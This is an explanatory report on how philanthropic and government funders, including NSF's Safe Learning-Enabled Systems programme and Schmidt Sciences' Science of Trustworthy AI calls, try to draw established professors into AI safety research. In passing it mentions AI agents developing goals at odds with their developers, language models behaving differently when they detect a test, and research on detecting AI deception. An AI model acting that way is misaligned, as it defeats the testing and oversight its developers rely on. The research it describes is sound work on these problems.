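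Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, criticized Tsimerman's new career, writing that it was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", according to BetaKit. The worry is reasonable, because brilliance in number theory doesn't guarantee brilliance at AI safety, and the move is a loss to mathematics. Tsimerman told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are "extremely comfortable" working on problems whose answers they don't know. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, a December essay for Time, Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to a rigorous understanding of AI's foundations, though the institute hasn't yet had a chance to show whether he is right.

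His case shows that an academic at the top of another field can decide to work on safety, and that a funder can then help him reach his peers. It doesn't show that money can produce such decisions, since he announced his move to OpenAI before he announced the institute. We also can't tell from one Fields medallist how many other eminent researchers heard similar arguments and kept to their own work.

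His reasons may not apply to other academics either. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* quotes him as saying that AI will make being a mathematician "not a profession anymore". Models had already proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture and disproved the better-known Jacobian conjecture. This gives mathematicians a strong reason to consider other work, but professors in fields that AI has changed less may not feel the same pressure.

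### Getting academics to change their work, and keep at it

A funder that offers money for AI safety gives researchers a reason to describe their existing work as AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund had encountered something similar by 2020. A representative said the fund had received applications from professors, including one with tens of thousands of citations, and declined them largely because the work was "only tangentially related" to its aims. The representative said the applications were often excellent but seemed designed for some other purpose, and that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same plans were also among the best for the long-term future.

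A professor who applies to a new funder will naturally look for a connection with existing research. This needn't be dishonest, and sometimes the connection is real. To guard against weak connections, Open Philanthropy published eligibility criteria for each research area and warned applicants that they might have to link their proposals to the dangers that concerned it. One danger was that AI agents with roughly human abilities might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. Another was that safety techniques that work on today's systems might fail on much more capable ones.

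Strict criteria make it harder for academics to relabel existing work as safety research, but they favour people who already know the field over those who have barely thought about it. Open Philanthropy compromised by asking for very little at first and more later, and by letting some applicants revise and resubmit their first attempt. This works only if its overstretched evaluators have time to identify which applicants have really shifted to safety research.

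Lack of time is easier to fix with money. Vollmer's buy-outs would release a professor from teaching, the new institute offers a semester away, and Coefficient Giving's career grants can cover a sabbatical. But all of these are temporary, and the professor then returns to the same courses, colleagues and unfinished papers. Start-up packages may do better because they go to people who are still deciding what their lab will study.

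Professors who do switch may not stay in universities. Cohen writes of AI companies "raiding universities", and Tsimerman is an example. Open Philanthropy accepted this risk in its RFP, telling people they could apply for money to start a lab even if they thought they might go into industry instead.

Whether such a departure is a loss depends on what the funder wanted. Tsimerman told the Toronto Star that the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine learning lab, so the move may help his research. But a funder that wanted another university supervisor would be worse off, since a lab like Krueger's can't train students for long without its professor.

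Coefficient Giving thinks many staff at leading AI companies could do more good as founders, and hopes to reach some of them through Project Tailwind. The higher salaries it favours may also help safety organisations hire from those companies, but they could give professors another reason to leave their universities.

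## How do the National Science Foundation and Schmidt Sciences fund established academics?

In February 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is any system that includes machine learning, such as a self-driving car or software that helps doctors choose a treatment. Open Philanthropy used the programme to try to reach American professors two years before it issued its own request for proposals.

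Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to research projects. The grant was about a fifth the size of all the technical AI safety grants Cotra reported for 2022. NSF planned to spend a total of $20 million. If that included the $5 million, NSF was adding three federal dollars for each private one, though it might have spent some of that federal money on similar research anyway.

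### NSF's terms

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes two rounds, each with $10 million for about nine awards. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

Only universities, colleges and research or educational non-profits in the United States could apply. A researcher could join only one proposal per deadline and hold at most two awards. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures couldn't take part, even as unpaid collaborators.

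NSF required applicants to define in plain English what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, and to state the conditions under which it would stay safe. They also had to propose a way to measure how well the system met that definition, and a plan for testing the method. Larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system. For example, researchers working on a drone might define safety as never coming within a metre of a person, assume winds below a certain speed, and then fly the drone to see whether the method gave the right warnings.

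NSF would return a proposal without review unless it had a labelled section on each of these points. It also excluded projects that would improve a system's safety only by making it more accurate, which made it harder for applicants to relabel ordinary machine learning as safety research. Defending systems against attackers was also out of scope, although Open Philanthropy later made adversarial machine learning one of the five clusters in its 2025 call.

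Three to ten outside experts usually reviewed each proposal, an NSF programme officer made a recommendation, and senior NSF staff decided, ideally within six months. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read anonymous reviews, and later the projects' progress reports, but they had no vote. Having NSF do the evaluation suited a funder with plenty of money and too few staff, but it meant Open Philanthropy gave up control over which projects it paid for.

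It may have had more influence over the call itself. NSF hoped to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it welcomed research into the internal logic of trained models. People in AI safety had been discussing both subjects for years, but the subjects were less common in engineering.

### The projects NSF chose

In October 2023, NSF announced 11 projects that would share $10.9 million, according to ExecutiveGov. That was two more projects and about 9 per cent more money than NSF had planned for a round.

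These all came from the first round, because proposals for the second weren't due until January 2024. NSF probably made more awards later. *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, from Penn Engineering's ASSET Center, lists 21 talks by the programme's investigators at a meeting in February 2025. About nine of the talks don't match any of the 11 projects, and NSF had planned nine awards for its second round. If that round also cost about $10 million, NSF spent roughly what it intended on the programme.

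Most of the 11 projects NSF announced concern machines that move or control something. A team at the University of Virginia set out to generate rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software might fail, and then to strengthen the software against those failures. Researchers at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University are developing ways to check the safety of autonomous systems when information about their surroundings is incomplete. NSF's award abstract, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, describes plans to try these methods on small autonomous cars and in a simulator.

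A Harvard project is much closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns. According to its title, it takes a theoretical view of generative AI safety in both the near and long term, and it aims to find mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. Judging by NSF's summaries, only this project and one led by the University of California, Los Angeles, focus on generative AI.

Open Philanthropy's worries included AI agents with goals of their own. The designers of the car in Virginia chose its goal, and the danger is that the car will pursue it badly. Some of the methods may still be useful for language models, whose testers also look for rare situations in which they fail. But a language model, unlike a car, may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that Schmidt Sciences put on its 2026 research agenda.

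A few of the later projects look somewhat closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns, judging by their talk titles. Daniel Brown of the University of Utah spoke about learning what people want when the evidence is uncertain, and Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State University spoke about aligning AI agents' norms with human norms.

### Who took part, and what came next

The February 2025 meeting was open to invited researchers from outside the programme. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Science of Safe AI*, their report on the meeting, that most of the funded investigators came from control theory (the mathematics of keeping machines on course), formal methods (ways of proving that software meets a specification) or cyber-physical systems (which combine software with physical machinery). The organisers also invited people who worked on machine learning theory and language models,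 because they thought the programme needed both.

NSF had therefore paid established researchers to work on machine learning safety. But engineers in these fields had worried about the safety of aircraft and industrial machinery for decades, so many of them only needed to extend that work to machine learning components. Recruiting such researchers is easier than persuading someone to care about safety for the first time.

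The participants defined safety differently. Some meant a precise constraint, such as a drone never hitting the ceiling, while others meant avoiding harm or catastrophic failure. One working group discussed attacks on language models and AI agents, a subject the original call had excluded.

Alur and colleagues argue that companies neglect safety because it is hard to turn into revenue, so it is a good subject for government-funded university research. They want a research programme to bring together specialists in formal methods, machine learning theory, large AI models and human-AI interaction. Their case is sensible, though many of the participants could expect to apply for the money.

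NSF has since archived the programme, as its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page shows. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, though some of the larger projects may run until 2028. Alur and colleagues were still calling for a broader programme in 2025, which suggests NSF had not replaced the old one by then. Open Philanthropy, meanwhile, had launched its own request for proposals, with a planned budget twice that of the NSF programme.

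### Schmidt Sciences' first two rounds

Schmidt Sciences also entered the field in February 2025. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on testing and evaluating large language models, with average funding of about $370,000 each. Schmidt Sciences said that academic expertise was underused and that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute effectively, so researchers in the programme could also get computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models.

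Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* explains that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have less commercial reason to fund basic research whose benefits are distant or spread across society. Philanthropy can pay academics and non-profits to do this basic research instead.

Gleave had thought professors were hard to recruit because they follow their own interests. Schmidt Sciences' account suggests that some are willing to work on safety but can't afford to. If so, a fairly small award and some computing time could get them started quickly.

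Schmidt Sciences' first winners included some famous academics. Yoshua Bengio, of the Mila institute in Quebec, was already one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University sat on OpenAI's board. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton was a less obvious choice, since he is known for *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. His inclusion suggests that Schmidt Sciences didn't expect everyone it funded to share the same view of AI's dangers.

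In the spring, Schmidt Sciences asked for research on inference-time compute, the extra computation a model uses while working out an answer. Applicants to *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) first wrote 500 words on the most critical safety problem or opportunity that inference-time compute had created. The funder considered their track records and asked those it invited to the next stage how quickly they could begin. This favoured professors who already had staff and equipment for studying language models. Schmidt Sciences excluded conventional formal verification unless it related to inference-time compute, so many investigators NSF had supported would have needed a new subject to apply.

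Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects under this theme. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports $300,000 for Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington to study motivated reasoning in language models, which is reasoning biased towards a preferred conclusion. The project builds on the research she was already known for, on human-like biases in language models. Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award* describes another award, to Syrgkanis and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon. They want to make the reasoning that a model writes out a better guide to how it reached its answer.

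### Larger awards in 2026

The programme, by then called the Science of Trustworthy AI, became much more ambitious in 2026. Schmidt Sciences split its main call into two tiers and was most interested in the larger one, which sought projects that could change what the field believes is possible. It also took part in two smaller calls. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes one of them, a pilot on detecting and reducing deception in AI models. The other was a joint $10 million call on the safety of many interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists the other partners as the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, with support from Google.org.

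| Call | Award | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time compute, 2025 | up to $500,000 | 12 to 18 months |
| Trustworthy AI, 2026, smaller tier | up to $1 million | 1 to 3 years |
| Trustworthy AI, 2026, larger tier | $1 million to more than $5 million | 1 to 3 years |
| Interpretability pilot, 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 years |
| Multi-agent safety, 2026 | up to $1 million | 1 to 2 years |

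In the main call, Schmidt Sciences preferred proposals from several lead researchers and labs working together. Individuals could also apply, and the call was open to universities and non-profits worldwide. A partnership can pair a specialist from another field with someone who knows how to train and test large models, so each has less to learn. But the specialist might contribute only a small piece and change very little.

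Schmidt Sciences expected to tell applicants its decisions in summer 2026. The news list on its *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations* runs to late October and includes 28 new fellows in a separate AI programme, but no awards from this call. Schmidt Sciences may well have chosen the winners without announcing them. Caliskan's lab didn't publicise its award from the 2025 round until April 2026, about 11 months after the deadline for initial applications. Results of the multi-agent call were due in the autumn, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*.

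### Overhead and computing

A grant to a professor normally goes to the university, which uses part of it for indirect costs such as buildings and administration. NSF set no special limit on these costs for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Schmidt Sciences limits them to 10 per cent of the award, as it did in 2025.

If a university normally adds 50 per cent to the direct cost of a project, a $1 million grant leaves about $667,000 for the research. Under Schmidt Sciences' limit, at least $900,000 would go to the research, or 35 per cent more. But the university still has to maintain the laboratory and must find the rest of the money elsewhere. A rich university can probably do this more easily than a poor one, which may hesitate to let its professors apply.

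Access to computing is another practical obstacle. NSF's programme included an annual meeting for researchers and their students but did not provide its own computing. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences offered either money for computing or time on its own machines, along with help from software engineers and credits for companies' models. A professor who has never trained a large model may have nobody in the lab who can manage the equipment, so the engineers could be as useful as the hardware.

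### How far a professor has to move

A professor who specialized in control theory could win an NSF award for work in that field. The proposal had to address safety seriously, but the professor could keep much the same subject, colleagues and journals. NSF could attract more established researchers this way, and Open Philanthropy got a lot of research on robots and vehicles.

Schmidt Sciences asks academics for a bigger shift in research focus. Its staff and outside reviewers look for projects that would reduce risks from the most advanced AI systems. In the larger tier, they prioritize work that is demonstrably a primary focus for the lead researcher. This should discourage eminent professors from lending their names to a project and leaving others to run it.

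The same rule could keep out some of the academics whom Schmidt Sciences considers underused. A professor with five doctoral students halfway through theses on other subjects can't easily make AI safety the lab's main subject. Academics who already work on AI safety, or who are just starting a lab, can meet the rule most easily. The smaller tier has no such priority, so a professor who is curious about AI safety would do better to start there.

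Schmidt Sciences wants ideas from outside the field. Its research agenda compares AI alignment with older problems in economics, law and control theory. Economists have long studied how to get someone to act in another person's interest when the two want different things. But an economist would have to do more than apply an old model. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences' research agenda for the joint call, excludes simple game-theory settings unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic AI agents.

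### Paying for students

NSF wanted to create a community of researchers, and Schmidt Sciences aimed in its 2025 call to enlarge the academic community working on technical AI safety. Both goals could lead to more supervision, but neither funder gave a shortage of mentors as its reason for supporting academics or set a target for how many newcomers its professors should train.

NSF asked reviewers to consider how applicants would mentor postdoctoral researchers. It also described training scientists and engineers as part of its mission, but this aim is not specific to AI safety.

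Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that awards can pay for doctoral students and postdocs, and says that earlier projects used them this way. Junior faculty can also apply if they show that they can carry out the project successfully. An award could let a professor supervise more people, but a lab might instead spend most of it on computing, or on students who would otherwise have had a teaching job or another grant.

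The length of the funding also affects whether a professor can take on a student. Gleave estimates that a doctorate takes three to five years, so an award of 12 to 18 months covers at most half of one. Schmidt Sciences' newer awards can last three years, but it usually pays them one year at a time and reviews progress before deciding on the next year. It can pay several years in advance if a university's rules or local law would otherwise prevent the university from hiring a postdoc. Otherwise, a professor may have to promise a student several years of work after receiving only the first year's money. NSF's standard grants suit a doctorate better because NSF commits the money for up to three or four years at the start.
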